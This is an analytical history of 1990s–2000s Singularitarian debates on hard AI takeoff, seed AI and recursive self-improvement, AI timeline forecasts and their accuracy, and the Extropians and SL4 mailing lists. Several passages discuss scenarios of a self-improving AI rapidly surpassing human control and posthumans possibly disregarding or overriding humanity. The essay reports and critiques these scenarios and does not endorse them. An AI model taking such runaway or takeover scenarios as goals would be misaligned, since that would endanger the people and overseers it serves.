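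Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come well below human level. His evidence was Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had also inspired his plan for Aicore. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discover and revise other heuristics, but it could not program itself to work in new domains. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that understands its own architecture can write new abilities or design a better AI, while one that doesn't can only make its existing methods more efficient. He therefore thought that understanding architecture was probably the Transcend Point. Also in 1998, he wrote that he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when Lenat ran Eurisko.

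Eurisko is only one program, so it is weak evidence of where AIs in general will get stuck. It shows that a self-modifying program can run out of improvements, but programs that overcome its difficulty might well meet another. Yudkowsky admitted he was only guessing when he called Eurisko's difficulty the last bottleneck.

Max More was sure that people would eventually build a human-level AI, but he doubted that it would quickly become superintelligent. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised, and he added an argument for it. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps evolution hit a universal bottleneck that will also stop AIs. He then answered that genes and the growth of nerve cells, not people themselves, wire human brains, and these processes are far less intelligent than a person. The point where evolution stopped is therefore a poor guide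 to where a mind that redesigns itself would stop.

He also thought that an AI with every human ability would already be far beyond human level, because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed. He compared it to a merger of the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him. The merged Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI with a similar advantage in programming would write much better code than the people who built it.

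How sudden the takeoff would be depended partly on the programmers' skill. If their code was much worse than evolution's, the first seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to reach human ability. Once it learned to match the brain's efficiency, that level of intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the rest to go further. If their code was better than evolution's, the AI might reach human ability with a tenth of a brain's computing power and then stay there for years, with no spare computing power. Yudkowsky thought it would get past that level within ten years, but he did not explain the figure.

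His overall guess was a stall followed by "a sharp snap upwards", which would begin below human level and quickly pass it. He still expected a hard takeoff, but now mainly because an AI that finally understood itself could do much more with the computers it already had, a reason that does not depend on Moore's law continuing.

### The 1998 debate on growth

*Singularity Analysis* began as a contribution to a debate that Hanson organised. Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself, More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the novelist Damien Broderick. Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each comment. The discussion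 then moved to the Extropians list from 6 to 19 September, as Hanson (1998) had announced in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*.

Hanson thought that people who expected an explosion were imagining an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter and finds the task equally hard each time. In practice, people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra years of education eventually add less, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Better tools had made computer engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder too. He added that a single gain in intelligence should cause a single jump in output, not faster growth from then on. This is true of one gain, but Yudkowsky expected each gain to cause another, so the dispute depends on how quickly the gains get harder.

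More's argument was less about the AI's own progress than about its dependence on the rest of the world. Even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much effect on productivity. He therefore expected a slower change, which he called a Surge. His argument applies best to an AI that has to work through the existing economy, and he acknowledged that full-blown nanotechnology and robotics would change those conditions.

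Replying to the thirteen, Vinge reduced his concept to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress it produced would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He still thought the transition would be extremely fast but hoped it would be slow, because that would be much safer.

Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount to what programs can do. If this law held, large software projects would keep failing, and nobody would ever build a human-level AI. He did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

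If a law like this applied to AIs that were already doing research, progress would still accelerate but would not reach infinity in a finite time. For example (the illustration is not Vinge's), if their effectiveness rose from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 with successive doublings, the two-year intervals would become 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years. The intervals would keep shrinking, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.

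On the list, Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that most thoughtful people could accept that the world might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of progress. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected such a change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson understood Vinge's reasoning to be that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

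Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about this in messages that Hanson later selected for publication. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that computers were still too weak to make a noticeable difference, but that in a few decades their total power would exceed that of all human brains, and the world's problem-solving power might then grow with it. Hanson replied that, even if so, the world's problem-solving power would double about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

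Hanson then turned to the passage in "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace of hardware improvement. If it was all of humanity's, hardware should have improved faster as the world's population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it was only the hardware researchers', doubling their number next year should halve hardware's doubling time, and he didn't think anyone expected that.

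Yudkowsky answered that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that nothing justified the assumption that the doublings would go on forever, or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he considered the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He wrote that once technology could enhance intelligence, the rate of progress would depend on the progress already made, and that such feedback tends to run to extremes. He expected the Singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with superhuman scientific ability.

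About an hour before this reply, Damien Sullivan had agreed that each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, and that computers would take over more of the work. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he wrote. "I don't see why." The reply leaves this question open. Positive feedback can produce either kind of growth. With compound interest, for example, savings double at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. In explosive growth, the intervals get shorter, and Yudkowsky had no measurements to show that this would happen.

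On 15 September, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, having decided that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about speed.

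Yudkowsky offered to defend Vinge's idea for him. He thought the idea was correct but, as he wrote in a message that Hanson quoted, too abstract to debate without a specific model. Since Vinge was busy, Yudkowsky thought his own analysis should count as a defence. Hanson objected that its assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge probably had in mind. He meant Yudkowsky's belief that an AI could leap ahead through a few big discoveries. Hanson himself thought progress in AI came from many small insights that take years to accumulate.

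### Could people understand posthumans?

The participants also debated whether people could know anything about the minds that would follow, which they called posthumans. Vinge had compared a person trying to understand them to a goldfish trying to understand people.

Hanson thought the goldfish fails because it cannot think abstractly at all. In his view, humans have enough language and general reasoning to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. He thought the future was as hard to foresee as usual, but not hidden behind an opaque wall. Broderick, who called the Singularity "the Spike", also took Vinge to mean only that people could not predict the future confidently, and wanted them to respond with hard thinking instead of reverence.

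Finney argued that people might predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts, even if people were like insects to them. A butterfly doesn't know what a human is, but its habit of avoiding large animals protects it from humans too. Lice and cockroaches have thrived around people for thousands of years with equally crude models of them. Such models don't help cockroaches once people decide to exterminate them, so the example is only partly reassuring.

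Sullivan went further and argued that human brains are general-purpose computers, so a person with enough time could understand anything a computer can do. Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis* that simulating a process is not the same as understanding it. A person with unlimited paper could carry out every step of a program with 10^18 internal states. But a human brain has only about 10^14 synapses, too few to represent the program's behaviour as a whole. The person would therefore understand the program no better than silicon atoms understand the chip they are part of.

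Even so, he thought some things about posthumans would be comprehensible. He thought the fate of humanity might depend on three simple questions: do superintelligences need more matter or energy, do they value humans, and if they do, would they upgrade people by force? He said he had excellent arguments on both sides of each question and no idea what the answers were.

Vinge's intuition still favoured strict unknowability, but he told Hanson that he found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but have extraordinarily good intuition because so much was going on beneath it. Michael Lorrey suggested that people who enhanced themselves would see further ahead as they went, so the Singularity would always recede like a horizon. Vinge answered that a few cells grow into a child, but nobody would describe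 this as the embryo approaching a horizon, because the change is so large that it is hard to say the same individual went through it.

### From the 2008 debate to the evidence of 2026

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about whether progress would come from a few big discoveries or many small ones, in an exchange of more than fifty chapters on whether AIs would "foom". Hanson expected competing projects to share most of their advances, so no single AI would leave the rest of the world behind.

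Yudkowsky had by then moved a long way from the doubling argument. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years in the future. He expected this to shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because computing power was not what limited their research. Hanson and Kitchen had told him much the same in 1996. This argument allows a runaway only if the designers themselves run on the faster machines, and even then other limits may take over.

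He now preferred to compare self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, one of the models that *Why AI may not foom*, a later LessWrong post, takes from the debate. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if each causes even slightly more than one. A small change in conditions can therefore have an enormous effect, and slow progress before that threshold would not show that progress will stay slow. The comparison also partly answers Sullivan, because although a chain reaction is only exponential, each round takes so little time that the difference would hardly matter to people nearby.

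Economists have since made the condition for a runaway more exact. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The paper shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. Suppose, for example, that AI that is 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output improves AI by 0.8%. The original 1% improvement then leads to a further improvement of only 0.4%, and the effect dies away, as it does before Yudkowsky's Transcend Point.

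Using a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loops are not yet strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, but that they seem to be getting stronger. They also say that AIs might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at the wider range of tasks that people pay for. Runaway progress inside the laboratories could then have a much smaller effect outside them, as More had expected for different reasons.

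*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. This threshold plays the same role in a general model of AI research as the condition that r is less than 2 plays in the doubling argument. On this model, the speed of current progress is a poor test of who was right in 1998, because AI can improve rapidly for other reasons while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

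## When did they expect it?

A hard takeoff would be quick, but it could begin at any time. Around 2000, Singularitarians and the people they read mostly gave dates between 2005 and 2040. These dates are hard to compare because they referred to different events and some were never predictions.

### Forecast, deadline and target

In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky forecast AI for 2020 at the then-current pace, but his target was a seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005. His deadline for avoiding harm was the arrival of nanotechnology. He said 2010 was "not the most likely date" but probably the deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He also warned that nobody could count on finishing by 2005, or on having until 2020.

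Yudkowsky based the deadline on Drexler's forecast, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. After adjusting for later developments, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% chance by 2012. He then moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier.

These figures explain why he preferred 2005. If he divided the remaining probability equally between earlier and later dates, he gave nanotechnology roughly a one-in-six chance of arriving before 2007. A seed AI finished in 2005 would therefore probably come first. By his revised estimate, one finished in 2010 would have only about even odds of doing so. To meet either date, the project had to do in five or ten years what he expected to take twenty at the current pace.

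He did not always distinguish the three kinds of date. By 2001 he gave his own team a substantial chance of building a general AI before 2010, so his target had become close to a forecast. His nanotechnology date also varied. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critique, quotes his view in 1999 that nanotechnology would probably emerge "no later than 2010", but in July of that year he gave the Extropians list a date of 2015. Someone preparing for a danger has good reason to plan for an early date, even though this does not make that date more likely.

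### The dates they gave

The table lists the main dates in the order people stated them. Moravec's date comes from *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page that collects such predictions. Kurzweil's date of 2029 comes from *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It is his date for a computer passing the Turing test, which it does if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Smart's range and Kurzweil's earlier date come from a page on Smart's website that J. R. Molloy copied to the Extropians list in September 2000, in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*.

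| Who | When stated | Date given | Event meant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | by 2000 | an ultraintelligent machine | personal judgement |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | human-level AI | trend in hardware |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | greater-than-human intelligence | mainly the trend in hardware |
| Bostrom | 1997 | 2004 to 2008, or 2015 to 2024 | a supercomputer as powerful as a brain | two brain estimates and Moore's law |
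| Krieger and colleagues | 1998 | about 2035 | the "near edge" of the Singularity | trend in computing per dollar |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | about 2020 | computers with a brain's speed and memory | trend in computer speed |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2020 | AI, at the current pace | personal best guess |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | a finished seed AI | project target, set by the nanotechnology deadline |
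| Smart | 2000 | 2010 to 2140 | a transition to "runaway complexity" | range of other people's opinions |
| Worley | 2000 or later | 2005 to 2010 | earliest hard takeoff | the most optimistic Singularitarians' opinions |
| Worley | 2000 or later | about 2030 | latest date for the Singularity | range of Singularitarians' opinions |
| Worley | 2000 or later | by 2040 | a Singularity by brute force | trying programs until one works |
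| Kurzweil | by 2012 | 2029 | a computer passing the Turing test | exponential trends in computing |

Two of these entries cover only hardware. Vinge expected machine minds to come some time after computers as fast as a brain. He thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably need hardware "substantially more powerful" than a brain.

Smart's outer limit is by far the latest date in the table, though he was reporting how widely computer scientists and futurists disagreed. He said many estimates fell between 2020 and 2030. By February 2001 he had raised the lower end of his range from ten years to twenty. Krieger and colleagues gave the latest single date for the Singularity itself, so the estimate in the Extropians' own FAQ was more cautious than those of most Singularitarians.

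Singularitarians were not sure that the Singularity would happen by 2030, the limit Worley gave. He wrote that most of them thought that if it had not happened by then, some disaster had probably prevented it, forever or for a very long time. This makes the forecast hard to test, because if it fails, people may not have survived to check it. It also fits badly with his fallback date of 2040, which would matter only if 2030 passed without either the Singularity or such a disaster, and most Singularitarians thought that unlikely.

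The fallback was to "try all code", using some kind of genetic algorithm, until a Friendly AI turned up. Trying literally all code would never work. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so doubling the computing power extends the search to programs only one bit longer. A genetic algorithm is much more selective because it keeps the better programs and varies them, but Worley did not estimate how much computing that would take, so his date has no visible basis.

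Smart's page also quotes Dan Clemmensen, who wrote in 1996 that because technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for the Singularity would come within about a year of it. Yearly doubling would have roughly this effect, since half of all the growth up to any point would have happened in the previous year. On this view, a lack of visible progress is hardly evidence against a near date until that date has passed.

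### From a brain estimate to a date

Most of the hardware dates come from the same short calculation. The clearest version is Bostrom's, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*:

1. Estimate the brain's computing power. Bostrom took 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, carrying 100 signals a second of 5 bits each. He rounded the result to 10^17 operations a second and treated it as an upper limit, because much of the brain's activity seems redundant. For a lower limit he used Moravec's figure of 10^14. Moravec had worked out how much computing a robot needs to do the retina's job and scaled this up to the whole brain.
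2. Find the best computer available. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second.
3. Count the doublings needed. The brain is about 67 times as powerful as this machine on the lower estimate and about 67,000 times on the upper one. Closing the gap takes about 6 doublings or 16.
4. Multiply by the doubling time, which Bostrom put at 12 or 18 months.

He concluded that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008, and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

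A hundredfold change in the brain estimate adds or removes about 6.6 doublings, because 2^6.6 is roughly 100. This moves the date by 6.6 years if computers double in power every 12 months, by 10 years if they take 18 months, and by 13 years if they take 24. The next table shows the dates for several estimates, counting from the end of 1997. Some are a year or two earlier than Bostrom's because he rounded up.

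| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10^16 (a hundred times Moravec's) | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper limit) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10^19 (a very detailed simulation) | 2021 | 2033 | 2045 |

The last row uses a figure that Bostrom added in 2005, after a Swiss project called Blue Brain set out to simulate brain tissue in much finer detail than he had assumed.

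The doubling time matters as much as the brain estimate. Krieger and colleagues also used 10^17 for the brain, though they counted bits instead of operations. Instead of a supercomputer, they considered the hundred PCs that someone could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring one engineer, which together handled about 2 × 10^12 bits a second. This starting point was almost the same as Bostrom's, but they assumed a doubling every two years and got 32 years, or 2030. That is still five years before 2035, which they called the most common guess.

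Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in estimating the brain's power changes the predicted date relatively little. Still, experts at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described disagreed enough to move the date by decades. Their estimates of how far computers fell short of the brain ranged from three orders of magnitude or less to ten. If hardware kept doubling in power every 18 months, a gap of three orders would close in 2007 and a gap of ten in 2042.

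However, the calculation does not give a date for the software. Bostrom thought neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain's basic principles in fifteen years, but he called this "a wild guess". He also expected it to take up to another decade for ordinary AI researchers to get access to machines as powerful as the best supercomputers. His later dates relied on Moore's law, though he doubted that it had much predictive power beyond about 2012.

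### How the dates turned out

The predictions with the nearest dates did not come true. No one had built Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2000, there was no hard takeoff between 2005 and 2010, and the Singularity Institute did not finish a seed AI by 2010. Vinge's range ends in 2030, which is also Worley's outer limit, and Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is 2029. AI has progressed quickly enough in recent years that it would be premature to call these predictions failures.

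Bostrom's hardware forecast was largely accurate. In October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate within Bostrom's range of dates. Supercomputers had doubled in power about every 13 months since 1997, close to the faster rate he had assumed. He was too optimistic only in 2000, when he expected IBM to have a machine about four times as powerful as Blue Gene/L by around 2005.

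But nobody knew how to turn this computing power into a mind. In the same 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. His original paper had set out a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, an article he wrote after that paper but before the postscript, argued only that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within half a century. In 2008 he explained that he had deliberately called the 2033 argument a case, and that all things considered he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

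His upper estimate has held up better. If AI laboratories needed 10^17 operations a second and got them up to a decade after the first such supercomputers, his figures imply that they might not have the necessary hardware until 2034, so by that estimate AI is not late. How well his method has held up therefore depends heavily on which estimate is used, and in 1997 there was no good way to choose between them.

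The nanotechnology forecast failed much more clearly. Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that the technology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and 2020 passed without a general-purpose assembler. Drexler's date of 2015 was wrong too. Krieger and colleagues were a little more careful. They thought nanotechnology might take as little as ten years, but one of them guessed twenty or twenty-five. They also passed on Tim May's warning that the main barrier was commercial, because each intermediate step had to make enough money to pay for the next and nobody had yet found profitable uses for those steps.

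The mistaken nanotechnology forecast matters more than the missed target of 2010, because Yudkowsky chose that target to meet a deadline based on the forecast. He wrote in the Plan that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020 to create a seed AI. He turned out to have longer than that, so nanotechnology gave the AI project no reason to hurry.

### Did anyone have the skill to predict AI?

Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, taking the midpoint of any range. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed a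 similar pattern.

They also tested the common joke that people like the Singularitarians expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had predicted AI within five years of their expected death, so the joke doesn't fit the evidence well.

Their best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predict alike, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded how each person had reached the prediction, such as by a model or on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error, and Armstrong divided the predictions again by the person's field:

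| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI here means AI with broad, human-like ability instead of skill at one task. The corrected figures are more relevant to the Singularitarians than the original finding, because the Singularitarians most resembled the two groups with the shortest timelines. Their own forecasts also fit the pattern. Yudkowsky's forecast in 2000 was for 20 years ahead, and Vinge's in 1993 was for 24 years ahead by Armstrong's midpoint rule.

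This clustering could arise without wishful thinking, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it and write about it, which makes their views easier to find. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, from a group that studies AI forecasting, estimates that the optimism of people who become experts shifts typical dates earlier by less than a few decades, and that public statements are less than a decade too early because people prefer to record short-term predictions. A 1970s survey supports this explanation. It covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and most of the computer scientists who answered thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

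More worryingly, predictions made after 2000 typically put AI about as many years away as earlier predictions did, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. If forecasters had been measuring progress towards a fixed date, the number of years remaining should have fallen.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a predictable amount of work, from progress that needs new insights. Chip improvements are an example of grind. They argued that a date based on Moore's law, such as the one in Bostrom's paper, is justified only if AI needs no further insights. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who had a separate argument about learning the brain's methods, but their distinction explains why his hardware forecast could succeed without establishing when AI would arrive.

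### Forecasts since then

Later forecasters have mostly expected human-level AI after the dates the Singularitarians gave. AI Impacts (2015) found that when surveys asked by what year human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, the median answer fell between 2040 and 2050. The median date in individual public statements was 2042, but the medians for AGI researchers and futurists were in the early 2030s.

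The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a more recent AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 but of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. The first term meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second meant the same for every occupation. The definitions sound almost identical, but the dates are 69 years apart, a larger difference than a hundredfold change in the brain estimate makes.

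In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts, as well as "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Its report, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, uses a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed.

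The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' two figures together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so their even-odds date is later. The year 2050 is 24 years after the survey, as far ahead as the midpoint of Vinge's range was in 1993.

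## How did the mailing lists shape what members believed?

Singularitarians lived far apart, so they argued about the Singularity's speed, danger and date mostly by email. The Extropians list was their oldest and busiest forum. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post introducing a search tool for its archive, counts about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. Many people on the list doubted the Singularity. Hanson attacked the doubling argument there, den Otter attacked seed AI, and Finney and colleagues spent two weeks of September 1998 disputing Vinge's idea.

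By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a second list with much less argument.

### The charter of April 1999

He announced it to the Extropians on 5 April 1999, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, and attached a charter. The announcement gives the opening date as 11 April, but the charter gives it as "Sunday, March 11th". The March date must be a mistake, because he did not publish the charter until 4 April, and 11 April 1999 was a Sunday while 11 March was a Thursday.

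Yudkowsky had heard three complaints about the Extropians list: members rarely discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. He therefore designed the new list to attract "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers, who would not tolerate many poor posts. Every applicant needed his approval, and he asked applicants how long they had known about the Singularity, which projects interested them, and what skills or resources they could offer.

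Yudkowsky openly based his admission standards on supply and demand. The movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so he would let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested, while enthusiasts with nothing scarce to offer had to meet the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and practicality. The list therefore did not select only for agreement, since a rich or famous person could join with hardly any commitment. Yudkowsky also expected members to influence one another. He hoped the tycoon would absorb some of the enthusiast's dedication and the enthusiast would pick up some of the tycoon's practical sense.

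Yudkowsky left members little room to change each other's minds by argument. They could not discuss personal improvement, whether a future was desirable in principle, or any question that did not involve an immediate choice, and they could mention philosophy and ethics only briefly. He sent all such discussions back to the Extropians list. Even a permitted article on strategy could receive only a response and one reply from its author. Anyone who wanted to continue had to go to the Extropians list, or wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality.

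Someone who read only the new list would see objections to a business plan but never the objection that the business ought not to succeed. Members could still debate the shared goal elsewhere, and the group had good reason not to reargue it every week. Yudkowsky could also remove people who he judged did not "reason properly", though he said that his control of the membership gave him no authority to decide who was a Singularitarian, "only the job of guessing".

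The charter also required members to hold a vote and get at least 80% support before saying what "Singularitarians" thought. Voters could also answer that the subject was unsuitable for a consensus. The rule let a fairly small minority block a statement, but only people Yudkowsky had already approved could vote. Suppose that 100 people take the Singularity seriously and 60 of them accept some claim about it. If 50 of those 60 join the list but only 10 of the other 40 do, the claim gets 50 votes out of 60, or 83%. Members could then present it as the Singularitarian view, although 40 of the 100 reject it.

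These limits did not apply to topics too sensitive for public discussion, which members could argue about at normal length. Members were to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its writer had marked it public, so the frankest arguments were the least likely to reach outsiders.

### The future shock levels

Yudkowsky published his scale of future shock levels in 1999 as well. "Future shock" was the writer Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. The scale has five levels:

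| Level | What a person can consider calmly | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | technology already in everyday use | most people |
| SL1 | virtual reality, living to a hundred, the frontier of current technology | programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | medical immortality, interplanetary exploration, major genetic engineering | science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading, intergalactic exploration | Extropians and other transhumanists |
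| SL4 | the Singularity, superintelligence, the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians |

The scale was partly advice on how to explain things. Yudkowsky thought that people could usually cope with ideas one level above their own, but that bigger jumps would frighten them.

Readers soon gave the shock levels (SL) a second meaning. In October 2000, Alex Future Bokov suggested on the Extropians list that New Agers scored as high as Extropians and lacked only the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky objected in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured "what you could take in stride", and he put New Agers at about SL −3 because pyramids could still impress them. But he admitted that almost everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated people, and thought he should probably revise the document to match.

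The two meanings can put the same person at different levels of the scale, and neither measures whether an idea is true. Hanson could discuss superintelligence for weeks without alarm, so by the original definition he was at SL4. Someone who used the scale to measure excitement might have placed him lower, because he doubted that AI would take off quickly.

In practice, people considered higher shock levels more correct, according to *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later LessWrong post that describes higher levels as belief in more radical technologies. This makes it easy to mistake disagreement for timidity. If someone calls a hard takeoff unlikely, a believer can conclude that the idea is too shocking for that person and ignore their reasons.

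The Foresight Institute's notice *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* inadvertently encourages this conclusion. According to the notice, readers have probably picked the right level if lower ones seem boring and higher ones "look flaky". By that test, someone who has studied the Singularity carefully and found the case for it weak belongs at SL3, along with people who have never thought about it. The institute, which promoted nanotechnology, was careful not to endorse any level as correct. But it also called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", which means deliberately designing ideas to spread, and suggested using careful wording to move people up the scale.

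*Shock Levels are Point Estimates* gives a neat explanation of why knowledgeable people seem to rank higher. Imagine two people who consider four possible technologies for the next century:

| Technology | Ignorant futurist | Knowledgeable futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 20% | 70% |
| Faster-than-light travel | 20% | 8% |
| Psychic powers | 20% | 1% |
| Perpetual motion | 20% | 1% |

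Each column adds up to 0.8, so both people expect the same number of radical technologies on average. But if each describes only the most likely future, the ignorant person leaves out all of them and seems to be at SL0, while the other includes molecular manufacturing and seems to be at SL3. The difference in rank comes from rounding. The post makes an exception for SL4, which concerns the consequences of one technology instead of a sum of many.

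It also points out that a rational person cannot expect their own estimate to go up, because if they did, they should raise it now. Yet people who spent time with these ideas mostly moved up the scale. One commenter replied that this makes sense if the levels measure emotion, because someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can expect to be less afraid by the end. That seems right, and the lists could have affected their readers in the same way. Daily talk of superintelligence would make it feel ordinary whether or not the arguments were good, and a person could easily mistake this loss of fear for a gain in understanding.

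Another commenter, who called himself a former Singularitarian, said he was still comfortable with even the wildest scenarios without believing they would happen. He said the people who considered the higher levels more correct were the people at those levels.

### SL4 and the forums after it

The movement's main forum, SL4, took its name from the scale. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which cites the list's own index, dates the first message to 6 February 2000. In a short memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Worley remembered SL4 as a list that split off from the Extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas.

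SL4's members argued at length about ethics, consciousness and free will, which the 1999 list's charter had excluded. But SL4 also restricted discussion. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited the Extropians to its first live chat, held on the Extropy Institute's server on 9 February. He warned them that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and that advanced subjects usually took priority over "rehashing the basics". Asking whether a seed AI could work at all probably counted as rehashing the basics. Such a rule keeps experienced members from getting bored, but it also means they seldom have to defend the assumptions their other beliefs depend on.

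The SL4 list seems to have faded away without a formal ending. On 3 February 2009, Riikonen was still using it to ask for news about Kurzweil's school, in *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*. In 2011, a subscriber proposed closing the list because hardly anyone posted, and few people replied. The archive's pages are dated 17 July 2013, but that is only when someone last generated them. The list was therefore in use for at least nine years, though its closing date is uncertain.

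By then the conversation had moved to blogs. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and its early contributors included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hal Finney, all of whom had taken part in the 1998 debate on Vinge. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material. Blog posts could reach people who had never subscribed to an email list or searched its archive.

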